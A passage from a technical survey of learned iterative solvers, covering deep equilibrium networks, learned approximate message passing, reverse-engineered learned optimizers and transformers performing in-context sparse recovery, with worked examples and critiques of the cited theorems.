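| Two networks, with descent constraints | 4.28% | 0.024% | 1.40% |
| Two networks, without them | 3.30% | 0.553% | 11.97% |
| OSQP | 0.39% | 0.059% | 2.49% |

The descent constraints reduced the mean violation by a factor of 23 but slightly worsened the objective. At this size, OSQP is highly competitive, with a far smaller gap and only moderately larger violations. The learned solver's advantage is speed on larger problems. With 10,000 unknowns, it took about half a second, while OSQP took about eight seconds to reach the same accuracy.

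Hadou and Ribeiro also used the method to set the power of 100 radio transmitters that interfere with one another. Six learned price updates performed about as well as 600 ordinary ones, and the descent constraints lowered the mean violation from 0.153 to 0.06. But in this experiment the setting for the first network allowed its gradient norm to grow by 5% per layer, whereas the convergence theorem requires it to shrink, so guaranteed descent in that network cannot explain the improvement. The constraints may have helped by preventing large excursions.

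### Running past the trained depth

Gregor and LeCun warned that LISTA might not converge beyond its trained depth. Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021), in *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, found this problem in networks that reconstruct images. Their main example repeats the layer

x_{k+1} = R(x_k + ηAᵀ(b − Ax_k)),

where a trained denoising network R takes the place of soft thresholding. Every layer uses the same R, so anyone can run the network for as long as they like. After training for ten iterations, it worked well only at ten, and further iterations made the images much worse. Sharing weights and keeping the true matrix A in every layer did not prevent this.

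Their alternative is a deep equilibrium network, which applies the loss to a fixed point, a vector x∞ that the layer leaves unchanged. Writing the layer as f(x; b), this means x∞ = f(x∞; b). Once the estimate reaches x∞, more iterations cannot spoil it. Training needs the derivative of x∞ with respect to the weights θ, and differentiating both sides of the equation gives

∂x∞/∂θ = (I − ∂f/∂x)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ, evaluated at x∞.

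The formula involves only the fixed point, so training does not have to store the iterations that led to it, and memory no longer limits depth.

These networks gave good images over a wide range of iteration counts. On scans with a quarter of the usual measurements, the network above reached 33.66 dB as an equilibrium network and 32.49 dB as an unrolled one. The equilibrium result required Anderson acceleration, a classical technique that combines several past iterates; plain repetition gave only 31.86 dB. In one test with an eighth of the measurements, the unrolled version of another algorithm did better than its equilibrium version, reaching 31.82 dB compared with 31.38 dB. Running to convergence also took 1.17 seconds per image instead of 0.25.

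A fixed point is useful only if the iterations reach it. They do if the layer is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together by at least a constant factor. Gilton and colleagues give conditions on R that ensure this, but for the layer above, the conditions require AᵀA to have no zero eigenvalues. AᵀA always has zero eigenvalues when there are fewer measurements than unknowns, so the theorem does not cover their scans, although the iterations appeared to converge.

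#### Networks that overthink

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, studied the same failure in networks that were not derived from an existing algorithm. These networks solve puzzles by applying one trained block repeatedly, so harder puzzles can have more iterations. Earlier versions "overthink", meaning that their accuracy collapses after too many iterations, even on puzzles they have already solved.

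Bansal and colleagues made two changes. The first, recall, feeds the puzzle into the block at every iteration, as unrolled networks do with b. The second, progressive loss, runs the network for a random number of iterations, then trains it to finish from there in a random number of additional iterations. This teaches the network to improve whatever state it is given, and makes it less likely to learn behaviour specific to one iteration, such as the fifth.

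They trained on small puzzles with at most 30 iterations. The puzzles were 9 × 9 mazes and 32-bit strings, where each output bit indicates whether the number of ones so far is odd. The table shows the best accuracy on much larger puzzles for networks that had learned their training set. The last column shows results on 13 × 13 mazes with noise added to the network's internal state after the first iteration.

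| Training | 512-bit strings | 59 × 59 mazes | Mazes with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progressive loss only | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Recall only | 96% | 83% | 100% |
| Both | 97% | 97% | 100% |

Bansal and colleagues also ran networks with recall for 50 iterations, then replaced their internal state with the state from a different maze. The networks still solved the original maze in at least 97% of cases. A network without recall cannot recover because the swap removes all its information about the original maze.

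In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of swap into a general measure of path independence. A network is path independent if its starting point doesn't affect the final result. To test this, they solve one problem, use the final state as the starting point for another, and compare the result with the one reached from the usual starting point. Repeating x → (x + 1)/2 is path independent, since it always converges to 1, while repeating x → x + 1 is not.

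Across tasks including mazes and matrix inversion, path-independent networks kept improving with more iterations, while path-dependent ones deteriorated beyond their trained depth. The relation seems at least partly causal. On the bit strings, using random starting points during training increased both path independence and accuracy on longer strings, and penalizing path independence reduced both. *i-DEQ* (2026) proposes a stable equilibrium network with inertia, a form of momentum, for image restoration.

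### Steady layers and safeguards

Some unrolled networks do descend. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the error of LISTA with coupled matrices fell exponentially with depth. They built up the network one layer at a time. Hadou and colleagues tried two such training procedures on LISTA without the coupling, but neither removed the flat stretch in the middle. The coupling could plausibly explain the contrast, but so could differences in the two studies' data, targets and starting vectors.

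A safeguard can restore a guarantee without changing the training. As Hadou and colleagues describe it, the solver checks each layer's output against a descent criterion at run time. If the output fails, the solver discards it and takes a step of the classical algorithm instead.

A safeguard based on the objective F would correct the two-column LISTA network's wrong code for the patch a₁ − a₂. F rises from 0.1 at the starting point, where the code is zero, to 0.181 at the network's output, so the safeguard would reject that output and take an ISTA step instead, which gives the correct code.

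A safeguard also steers the estimate back toward the classical algorithm's solution. In the three-vector example, the fourth layer of the network with shrinking thresholds moves the estimate from 0.875 to 0.938, toward the true value of 1. This raises F slightly, so the same safeguard would replace the move with an ISTA step to 0.892. The estimate would then move toward the Lasso solution at 0.9, which is a worse answer if the network is meant to recover x*.

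### Which designs favour descent

Coupled updates restrict the layers more than free ones do. A coupled layer changes the estimate only through the residual b − Ax and the threshold, so it cannot overwrite a bad estimate with an answer computed from b. It can still overshoot if its matrix is too large. Learning only step sizes restricts the layers further, but does not ensure descent at every layer.

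A network that shares weights across layers cannot learn a special jump for its last layer, unless the number of past iterations can be inferred from the current estimate. Sharing weights is also necessary for running the network for more iterations than it was trained with. Anil and colleagues argue that path independence requires both shared weights and access to the problem at every iteration, because without that access, a network whose result does not depend on its starting point would not depend on the problem either. The failure of Gilton and colleagues' ten-iteration networks shows that the two together are not sufficient.

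The loss then has to reward good behaviour at more than one fixed depth. Descent constraints, fixed-point losses and progressive loss all do this, but scoring more iterations does not always help. In a preliminary test, Bansal and colleagues penalised long running times by giving later iterations more weight in the loss. The resulting networks solved 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes but no 59 × 59 mazes. Progressive loss instead trains the network from many intermediate states, which is closer to what a longer run requires.

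## Trained solvers traced to known rules

A network can improve its estimate at every layer without following a known rule, but researchers who inspected two kinds of trained solver did find known rules. The first kind unrolls approximate message passing (AMP), a relative of ISTA, and can learn the theoretically best version of AMP. The second kind, the learned optimizer, is a recurrent network trained to update the parameters of another model. Although it is not derived from an existing algorithm, researchers found that it uses momentum and other standard techniques.

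### How AMP keeps its errors simple

AMP looks like ISTA with one extra term. It computes

v_k = b − Ax_k + c_k v_{k−1}, then x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k + Aᵀv_k),

starting from x_0 = 0 and v_0 = b. The function f_k, called the denoiser, acts on each entry separately, and soft thresholding is one possible choice. The extra term, c_k v_{k−1}, is the Onsager correction, which comes from statistical physics. Its weight c_k is n/m times the average slope of the previous denoiser at its inputs. Soft thresholding has slope 1 where its output is nonzero and slope 0 elsewhere, so in that case c_k is the number of nonzero entries in x_k divided by m. With 250 measurements and 50 nonzero entries, c_k is 0.2.

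When the entries of A are independent Gaussians with variance 1/m, the Onsager correction keeps the error in the denoiser's input, x_k + Aᵀv_k, close to Gaussian. At the first step this input is Aᵀb, which without measurement noise differs from x* by (AᵀA − I)x*. Each entry of this error is a sum of many small random terms, so it is close to Gaussian even without the correction. This argument fails at later steps because x_k already depends on A and the algorithm multiplies by A again. The correction cancels the main effect of this reuse. Borgerding, Schniter and Rangan (2016), in *AMP-Inspired Deep Networks for Sparse Linear Inverse Problems*, plotted the errors for a 250 × 500 matrix. AMP's errors were Gaussian, while ISTA's were heavy-tailed, with more large errors than a Gaussian would produce.

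Every denoiser therefore has the same kind of task, which is to estimate a number X from X + τZ, where Z is standard Gaussian noise. The noise level follows a recursion called state evolution,

τ_{k+1}² = σ² + (n/m) × the average of (f_k(X + τ_k Z) − X)²,

where X is a random entry of x* and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The recursion becomes exact as m and n grow in proportion. A single number per step then predicts the error of an algorithm that works on very long vectors.

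The recursion also shows that the average squared error is smallest when f_k returns the conditional mean, the average of X given the noisy value. AMP with this denoiser at every step is called Bayes AMP. The shape of the denoiser depends on the prior, the distribution of the entries of x*. If each entry is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the best denoiser is tanh(y/τ²), which pushes values towards −1 and 1. For a sparse prior, the best denoiser pushes small values towards zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged.

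With a standard Gaussian prior, the recursion can be computed by hand. The best denoiser is y/(1 + τ²), and its error per entry is τ²/(1 + τ²). With half as many measurements as unknowns and no noise, τ² starts at 2 and then falls to 4/3, 8/7 and 16/15. The corresponding errors are 0.667, 0.571, 0.533 and 0.516, approaching 0.5. No method can do better than 0.5, because the measurements leave half of the directions undetermined.

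In general, Bayes AMP is provably optimal within a broad class of first-order methods, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat it on large problems of this kind. According to *Generalized Approximate Message-Passing for Compressed Sensing with Sublinear Sparsity* (2024), it outperforms the Lasso, and no method can achieve lower error when state evolution has only one fixed point. However, it requires knowing the prior.

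### Learned AMP

Borgerding and colleagues unrolled AMP with soft thresholding into a network called LAMP. It keeps A and the Onsager correction but replaces Aᵀ with a trained matrix, and each layer learns two numbers that scale its threshold and its output. In their tests, about a tenth of the 500 entries of x* were nonzero. AMP took 25 iterations to reduce the squared error to 0.04% of ‖x*‖², while LISTA took 15 layers and LAMP took 7. FISTA took 216 iterations to reach a slightly stricter target, and ISTA took 4,402.

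Borgerding and colleagues examined one layer of trained LAMP and found that the errors entering its denoiser were still Gaussian, the property that makes AMP work. The loss did not require this, and an unconstrained matrix could easily have destroyed it. They say it is unclear how to interpret the weights themselves.

*Distributed Memory Approximate Message Passing* (2024) notes that AMP performs poorly or diverges when the entries of A are correlated. In tests by Borgerding and colleagues, AMP diverged on a matrix with condition number 15, while LAMP still worked. They conjecture that LAMP's trained matrix acts as a preconditioner.

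Their second network gave a much clearer match. It unrolls vector AMP, or VAMP, which works for a far larger class of matrices. Each VAMP iteration combines b with the current estimate by the best linear formula, treating the estimate's error as Gaussian, and then applies a denoiser to each entry. An Onsager correction follows each of these two steps. The network learns the denoiser, the noise level and the three factors of A's singular value decomposition, A = USVᵀ.

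Borgerding and colleagues started U, S and V at random values to test whether training would find the right ones. The learned parameters were almost identical to those of VAMP given the true prior and noise statistics. The network and the algorithm also had indistinguishable errors on all three matrices tested, with condition numbers up to 100. When each layer had its own parameters, the layers learned nearly the same values. The initial weights can't explain the match with VAMP, though they were a possible explanation for the resemblance between some trained networks and ISTA.

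The design still determined much of the result. The first stage is the best linear estimate for some matrix whatever the weights are, so training only had to find the right matrix. Borgerding and colleagues point out that ordinary least squares can estimate A from the same training pairs. The denoiser is a more demanding test, and there a flexible function made of five straight segments, with no information about the prior, performed as well as the exact formula.

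### When training finds Bayes AMP

Karan, Shah and colleagues (2024) turned this observation into a theorem in *Unrolled denoising networks provably learn optimal Bayesian inference*. Their network keeps AMP's matrices but replaces each denoiser with a small neural network that takes one entry and an estimate of the noise level as input. Each layer applies the same small network to every entry and uses its derivative to compute the Onsager correction.

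The layers are trained one at a time, each to reduce the squared distance between its estimate and x*. If the earlier layers are already close to Bayes AMP, state evolution implies that the new layer receives X + τZ with nearly the right τ. The conditional mean of X given this value has the smallest squared error, so the target of training is the Bayes AMP denoiser. This learning problem is one-dimensional however long x* is, so the width and the number of examples in the theorem do not grow with n.

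The theorem assumes that A is Gaussian and that the entries of x* are independent, with mean zero and no heavy tails. It also assumes that the score, the derivative of the log-density of the noisy entries, changes at a bounded rate. The denoisers have one wide hidden layer, and each training step uses a newly drawn A. After T layers, the network's mean squared error is then at most, up to constants,

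(error of Bayes AMP) + (R²B²n/(mσ⁷))^{T+1} × ε,

plus a term that vanishes as n grows. R measures the spread of the prior, B is the bound on the score, and more width, data and training make ε as small as one likes.

Karan and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches good weights, a much stronger kind of result than Chen and colleagues' earlier one for LISTA, which showed only that good weights exist. But the bound is extremely loose at low noise. In their main experiment, σ² was 0.00002, so even with R and B equal to 1, the expression in brackets would exceed 10¹⁶, and the theorem raises it to a power that grows with depth. The theorem shows that learning Bayes AMP is possible in principle, but the evidence that realistic networks learn it comes from the experiments.

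In that experiment, Karan and colleagues used one fixed 250 × 500 matrix and a sparse prior like the one in Borgerding and colleagues' tests. The network's error followed that of Bayes AMP at every layer and reached −44.93 dB after 15 layers, compared with −45.33 dB for Bayes AMP. The network's squared error was therefore about 10% higher, though both errors were tiny. When the signal's entries were −1 and 1, the network finished 1.3% better than Bayes AMP. The learned denoisers, plotted layer by layer, had the shapes that theory predicts.

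Karan and colleagues then froze the denoisers and replaced A with other random Gaussian matrices, and the errors barely changed. This is stronger evidence than matching error curves, because it shows that the denoisers had learned something about the prior and did not depend on one particular matrix. Training layer by layer seems essential, however, because training all the layers together left the network stuck with poor denoisers. Borgerding and colleagues had similar trouble with LAMP.

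### Where the network did better or differently

Bayes AMP is optimal only for very large problems with suitable matrices. When Karan and colleagues also trained a matrix in place of Aᵀ, the network outperformed Bayes AMP on smaller problems. Its average advantage, measured in decibels, was 7% with 200 measurements, 16% with 150 and 37% with 100. Each problem had twice as many unknowns as measurements. They suggest that the trained matrix corrects for finite size, but no theory yet describes these corrections.

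The network also did much better with two non-Gaussian matrices. On one, which had a condition number of 1,091, both ISTA and Bayes AMP diverged. Bayes AMP still did worse than the network when given the network's trained matrix, so the trained denoisers and the trained matrix must depend on each other. Here the network no longer followed the textbook algorithm, and the plots of Bayes denoisers do not explain its performance.

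Training can leave part of a rule undetermined, as it did in rank-one matrix estimation, where the task is to recover x* from a noisy copy of the matrix x*x*ᵀ. With 1,024 unknowns, the network again followed Bayes AMP's error, and its later denoisers had the predicted shapes. Its early denoisers looked completely different from the Bayes ones but gave the same error. For roughly the first ten iterations, the estimates contain almost no information about x*, so training does not favour the Bayes denoiser over the many other functions that do equally well. A researcher who looked only at the early layers would conclude that the network runs some other algorithm.

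Karan and colleagues also tested ten-entry vectors drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians, so that the entries depend on one another. The network's normalised error was 0.69, compared with 1.88 for Bayes AMP. Returning all zeros would give an error of 1, so the comparison mostly shows that Bayes AMP fails on problems this small.

### Learned optimizers

An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, such as gradient descent or Adam. A learned optimizer replaces it with a neural network. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, studied recurrent ones that handle each parameter separately:

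h_{k+1} = F(h_k, g_k), x_{k+1} = x_k + wᵀh_{k+1}.

Here x is one parameter, g_k is its current gradient, and the vector h is the optimizer's memory. Momentum fits the same template with a single number as its memory, h_{k+1} = βh_k + g_k. In the learned version, F is a gated recurrent unit, a standard recurrent network, and training sets all its weights. The designers specified that the optimizer takes gradients as input and outputs updates, but not how the updates should depend on the gradients.

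Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained optimizers on four tasks: random linear regressions, the Rosenbrock function (a curved valley in two dimensions), a small network that classifies points in two interlocking crescents, and a convolutional network with 82,250 parameters that classifies MNIST digits. Each optimizer learned to reduce the average loss over a whole run. By that measure, it beat the standard methods momentum, RMSProp and Adam, each tuned over 2,500 settings. The measure rewards early progress, and in linear regression, momentum was still lowering the loss late in the run.

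To see what an optimizer does, researchers held its memory fixed and plotted its update against the gradient. The slope of this curve is the effective step size. For gradient descent, the plot is a straight line. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the ends of this line. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and RMSProp changes its slope.

### Momentum in the fixed points

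To see how the memory evolves, Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched numerically for fixed points of F with the gradient held at zero. Near such a point F is almost linear, and its Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to h, splits the memory into separate modes. Each mode follows

v_{k+1} = βv_k + αg_k + constant,

where β is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian. This is the momentum rule, with one timescale per mode.

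The equation alone is weak evidence, because almost any smooth recurrent network has this form near a fixed point. The optimizers' behaviour is stronger evidence. On the three tasks other than MNIST, the memory always converged to a single fixed point, and one or two modes accounted for most of the behaviour. Moving the memory along the main mode shifted the update curve up or down, as momentum does.

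The clearest case was an optimizer for linear regression that Maheswaranathan and colleagues examined partway through training, when it performed only as well as momentum. Its one important mode had the same β and step size as the best tuned momentum method, and running that mode alone reproduced the full network almost exactly. Classical formulas also give these best values. For example, a quadratic with curvatures between 1 and 10 has a best β of 0.27 and a best step size of 0.23. With more training, the optimizer outperformed momentum, and the single mode no longer fully described it.

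The table compares the mechanisms that they found in the fully trained optimizers.

| Mechanism | Linear regression | Rosenbrock | Crescents | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | One or two modes | One mode | One or two modes | Several modes |
| Clipping | Hardly used | Used for a small share of gradients | Curve flattens | Curve bends back |
| Step-size schedule | Rises, then falls | None clear | None clear | Rises, then falls |
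| Smaller steps after large gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | By another mechanism |

Clipping comes partly from the architecture. A gated recurrent unit keeps each memory value within a fixed range, so a network of this design cannot make an enormous update, however large the gradient. Training determines where the curve of update against gradient flattens. On linear regression, nearly all gradients fell in the straight part of the curve. On the Rosenbrock function most did too, but a small share were large enough to reach the flat ends.

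The learning-rate schedules appeared when the researchers fed the optimizer zero gradients. Its memory drifted towards the fixed point along directions orthogonal to the output weights, so the parameter did not move. The slope of the update curve changed during this drift, so the optimizer was in effect using its memory to track elapsed time.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues regard the step-size adaptation as a new mechanism. RMSProp keeps a running average of squared gradients and divides by its square root. In the learned optimizers, the memory has a different fixed point for each constant gradient, and these points form an S-shaped curve. A series of large gradients moves the memory towards one end of the S, where the update curve is flatter and the steps are smaller. RMSProp also takes smaller steps after large gradients, so a comparison of outputs alone might have classed these optimizers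 as versions of it. On MNIST, the memory could settle anywhere along a line of fixed points even with zero gradient, and its position on the line set the step size.

### What stayed unexplained

These optimizers were unusually easy to probe. They map one number to another, so researchers can plot the whole response, and they reuse the same weights at every step, so it makes sense to look for fixed points. For AMP, state evolution specified the right denoiser in advance. Chebyshev polynomials accounted for the learned step sizes, but researchers made that connection only after the puzzling schedules had appeared.

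Some of the MNIST optimizer's behavior remains unexplained. Its update shrank again for very large gradients in several networks trained from different random starts, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues found no reason for it. It also used smaller steps for biases than for weights, and larger steps in later layers. The optimizer may distinguish parameters by the sizes of their gradients, but the evidence is only correlational. The researchers also had no overall account of how the mechanisms combine, so it remains unclear how much each one contributes to beating the tuned baselines.

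One later approach replaces the network with a formula. *Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022) records a recurrent optimizer's inputs and outputs and searches for an equation that fits them, balancing accuracy against simplicity. A good fit shows that the formula behaves like the network on the recorded data, but the network may compute its updates in another way. When *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) applied a similar method to learned reinforcement learning algorithms, the formula with the closest fit consistently worked better than the one chosen partly for simplicity.

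Finkelstein and Brum (2026), in *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, searched directly for update formulas instead of training a network to act as the optimizer. In 25 of 30 small tests, they found a rule that beat the best tuned standard optimizer. The rules had no common form, though many combined momentum-like quantities with rescaling by past gradients. The search used ingredients of existing optimizers, including momentum, so it is not surprising that these reappeared.

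The same caution applies to newer learned optimizers. *Celo* (2025) and its successor *Celo2* (2026) use small feed-forward networks instead of recurrent ones. *Celo* computes hand-designed running averages of past gradients and passes features built from them to its network. Finding momentum in such an optimizer would be much weaker evidence that training discovers it than finding it in a recurrent network that received only the current gradient.

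## Sparse recovery in context by transformers

A trained LISTA network works for one measurement matrix A, because its weights encode the information it uses about A. A transformer can instead receive the matrix as input. The prompt lists the rows r_1, r_2, … of A, each with its measurement b_i = r_iᵀx*, and ends with a new row r whose measurement is missing. To predict rᵀx*, the transformer has to extract information about x* from the earlier pairs. This is called in-context learning, in which a model solves a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights.

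### Matching the Lasso from a prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer on random prompts like these. In their sparse task, x* had 20 entries, 3 of them nonzero, and the nonzero values and the rows were Gaussian. Training minimised the squared prediction error at every point in the prompt, so a single model learned to predict from either few or many examples.

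The errors in the table are scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Garg and colleagues measured the errors of the Lasso and the transformer, and the other two columns follow from the setup.

| Examples | Least squares | Lasso | Transformer | Trying every support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0 |

Least squares here means the shortest vector that fits the examples. With m examples, this vector captures on average m/20 of the squared length of x*. The transformer does much better at ten examples, so it must be using sparsity.

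The last column shows how much room for improvement remains. Three nonzero entries among 20 allow 1,140 supports, and with four or more noiseless examples, only the true support fits exactly (with probability one), so a program that tried them all would predict without error. The Lasso is a practical standard for this task, but a model that matches it at five examples is still far from the best possible prediction.

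Garg and colleagues point out that the Lasso has no closed-form solution and needs an iterative solver, whereas the transformer predicts in one pass. Their evidence on sparse problems consists only of average prediction errors, which don't show whether the layers act as solver iterations. For ordinary linear regression, they also differentiated the prediction with respect to the last row, r. If the prediction is rᵀx̂, this derivative is x̂, so it gives the model's implicit estimate without any choice of readout. On sparse problems, the same test could show whether that estimate contains exact zeros.

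Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, repeated the sparse task with a different 12-layer transformer and ten examples. This was the only one of their five tasks where the transformer did not match the best standard method. It still beat least squares and matched the Lasso for some values of λ.

### Gradient steps from attention, thresholds from ReLU

Bai and colleagues also proved that a transformer with suitable weights can run ISTA, one step per layer. Their construction reserves some entries at every position for the current estimate x_k. It uses attention with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero, in place of the usual softmax. A head then adds to the vector at a given position the average over j of

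ReLU(q·k_j) v_j,

where the query q comes from that position, and the key k_j and value v_j come from position j. The weights determine which entries go into each of these vectors.

Suppose one head's weights give q·k_j = b_j − r_jᵀx_k and v_j = ηr_j, and a second head has the same weights but with the signs of q and v_j reversed. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the two heads together add the average of η(b_j − r_jᵀx_k)r_j. This is a multiple of −Aᵀ(Ax_k − b), so the attention layer takes a gradient step on the squared error.

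The feed-forward network that follows acts on each position separately, which is all that soft thresholding needs. Two ReLU units compute it for each entry:

S_θ(v) = ReLU(v − θ) − ReLU(−v − θ).

The residual stream would still carry the old value v, and because v = ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v), two more units can cancel it.

To bring the Lasso objective within ε of its minimum, the theorem of Bai and colleagues requires a number of layers proportional to 1/ε, which reflects ISTA's sublinear rate. For a problem with 20 unknowns, 10 examples and a Lasso solution with squared length 3, the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA/10 is typically around 5, and the theorem requires about 600 layers to guarantee a gap of 0.1. Beck and Teboulle's bound for ISTA requires about 75 steps. With 12 layers, the theorem guarantees only that the gap is at most about 5.5, which is larger than the objective's value of about 1.5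 at the all-zero starting point.

A second theorem covers noisy measurements and gives a nearly optimal prediction error. The number of layers in the theorem grows in inverse proportion to the noise variance, so it gives no finite depth for the noiseless task in the experiments. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the approach to more general functions by writing them as combinations of fixed features and finding the coefficients with the Lasso. These results show that layers can act as ISTA steps, but they do not explain how 12 trained layers come so close to the Lasso.

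### LISTA with varying measurements

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery*, propose that the transformer learns a faster solver, fitted to the problems in its training data. They constructed a transformer whose layers compute

x_{k+1} = S_{θ_k}(x_k − M_k Aᵀ(Ax_k − b)/(2m + 1)),

where m is the number of examples in the prompt. The matrix M_k and the threshold θ_k are part of layer k's weights and stay fixed after training. They call this algorithm LISTA-VM, for LISTA with varying measurements.

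The attention layer works much as in the earlier construction. Each example takes two positions, one with the row alone and one with the row and its measurement, so the final row is at position 2m + 1 and attention divides by that number. Two heads compute the part of the gradient that depends on x_k, and two more compute the part that depends on b. A large negative constant in the first pair's queries switches off the positions without a measurement, so each row counts once. M_k enters the update through the values, which are M_k r_j instead of ηr_j.

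In the three-vector example, m is 2 and the divisor is 5. With M_k = (10/3)I and θ_k = 1/15, each layer is exactly an ISTA step. With M_k = 5I and thresholds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the layers reproduce the network that recovered (1, 0, 0) by halving its error at every layer.

#### Why LISTA fails on a new matrix

If we swap the first two columns of A and keep x* = (1, 0, 0), the measurements b become the old second column. A LISTA network with weights for the old matrix computes (−1/2, 1, −1/2) in its first layer and thresholds it to (0, 1/2, 0). Its later layers converge to (0, 1, 0), which would be correct for the old matrix. The squared error is 2, twice that of returning zero.

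LISTA-VM takes the new rows from the prompt. With M_k = 5I, its first layer computes (1, −1/2, −1/2) and thresholds this to (1/2, 0, 0). Later layers converge to x*. The matrix that multiplies the residual is M_kAᵀ, so it changes with A even though M_k does not.

Training LISTA on many matrices cannot solve the problem, because the network's only input is b. If A is a random Gaussian matrix, then the pairs (A, x*) and (−A, −x*) are equally likely and produce the same b. The best guess from b alone is therefore zero. LISTA with coupled weights does use A to compute the residual, but it multiplies it by a fixed matrix unrelated to the columns of a new A.

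Handling new matrices does not require a transformer or a learned M_k, since ISTA with learned step sizes and thresholds can do it too.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Liu, Zhou and colleagues proved that suitable weights make LISTA-VM converge linearly to x*. They assumed noiseless measurements, known bounds on the size of x* and of the rows, and rows drawn independently from a distribution with mean zero, uncorrelated entries and no heavy tails. The same weights then work, with high probability, for any new matrix from this distribution and for different numbers of examples.

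The number of examples has to be large, however. For x* with n entries, s of them nonzero, the theorem requires

m ≥ 8(4s − 2)²(log n + log s − log δ)/c,

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and c is a constant that depends on the distribution. With n = 20, s = 3 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5,100/c. For Gaussian measurements c can be at most 1/4, so the theorem needs more than 20,000 examples. With 20 noiseless examples, one could already solve the linear equations for x* directly. For three nonzero entries, the requirement drops below the number of unknowns only when x* has more than about 45,000 entries.

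The proof requires this many examples because it sets every M_k to a multiple of the identity, so each layer is an ordinary gradient step followed by a threshold. With enough random rows, AᵀA is close to a multiple of the identity, so error in one entry adds little error to the others. Shrinking thresholds remove that added error, as in the 2018 proof for LISTA with coupled weights.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe M_k as an approximate inverse Hessian and attribute the linear rate to this curvature information. If all the entries of the rows have the same variance and there are many examples, a multiple of the identity does approximate the inverse of AᵀA, but it then acts only as a step size. In the form covered by the proof, LISTA-VM differs from the ISTA transformer of Bai and colleagues mainly in its shrinking thresholds. The difference between its linear rate and ISTA's sublinear one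 is also partly due to the assumptions, since the sublinear bound covers every matrix and this theorem covers only random ones with many rows.

### The experiment

Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on problems the same size as those of Garg and colleagues, with 20 unknowns, 3 nonzero entries and 10 noiseless measurements. They trained two 12-layer transformers. The smaller one had four heads per layer, ReLU attention and 42 numbers at each position, as in the construction. The other was a standard GPT-2 model with eight heads per layer and 256 numbers at each position. The unrolled networks also had 12 layers, and ISTA and FISTA ran for 12 iterations.

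The table ranks the methods by prediction error when every test problem had a new matrix.

| Rank | Method | Training data | How the test matrix enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-2 | 64 million prompts | Through the prompt |
| 2 | Small transformer | 64 million prompts | Through the prompt |
| 3 | LISTA-VM | 100 new matrices per epoch, 340 epochs | Through the update |
| 4 | FISTA and ISTA | None | Through the update |
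| 5 | LISTA, LISTA-CP, ALISTA | One matrix | Learned or precomputed weights fit a different matrix |

The LISTA-family networks, when tested on the matrix they had trained on, performed about as well as the small transformer. The transformer was thus about as accurate on new matrices as networks that specialised in a single one, which is impressive whatever its layers compute.

When trained on many matrices, LISTA and LISTA-CP stayed at an error of about 3 throughout training. Predicting zero also gives an expected squared error of 3, because x* has three nonzero entries with variance 1. Neither network had therefore learned anything useful, as expected for a network whose only input is b. LISTA-VM reached an error of about 0.68.

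On this scale, the Lasso error of 0.08 that Garg and colleagues measured is about 0.24, and their transformer's error of 0.09 is about 0.27. If the two setups are as similar as they appear, LISTA-VM is much less accurate than a fully solved Lasso, and ISTA and FISTA did worse largely because they stopped after 12 iterations.

The comparison omits a natural competitor, ALISTA with a new matrix computed from A for each prompt. Liu, Zhou and colleagues ruled this out for training because they thought it would take too much computation. In the least-squares version described earlier, though, the matrix has a closed form that requires inverting only a 10 × 10 matrix.

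#### Vectors with a restricted support

In a second test, the nonzero entries of x* always lay among the first ten positions, in both training and testing. The two transformers improved sharply, although the restriction was not explicitly built into them, while the other methods improved little. Liu, Zhou and colleagues then built the restriction into LISTA-VM by setting the last ten columns of A to zero. Its error fell to about 0.07, almost ten times lower than before and similar to the small transformer's.

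This supports the view that the transformers had learned where nonzero entries can occur. It is much weaker evidence for LISTA-VM, because the restriction makes the problem easy. Ten measurements of ten unknowns determine x* exactly, so a model that ignores the last ten columns could use ordinary linear regression and would not need sparsity.

### Do the trained transformers run LISTA-VM?

Liu, Zhou and colleagues argue that a transformer uses information from its training tasks to form an optimiser suited to them, rather than applying one universal optimiser to every prompt. Their experiments fit this view well. The transformers outperformed ISTA and FISTA at equal depth, adapted to new matrices and exploited a restriction on the support that ISTA cannot learn.

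The more specific conclusion, that transformers execute LISTA-VM, has less support. The theorem shows that a transformer with suitable weights can implement the algorithm, and the experiment compares prediction errors. The main analysis does not decode the trained weights or compare the vectors between layers with LISTA-VM's iterates.

An existence proof that a transformer can run LISTA-VM implies that the best transformer of that size predicts at least as well. But a trained transformer that predicts better than the construction need not be using it. The small transformer had lower error than LISTA-VM at the same depth, even though LISTA-VM's matrices and thresholds were also trained. Either the transformer was using a different method, or training had not found the best weights for LISTA-VM.

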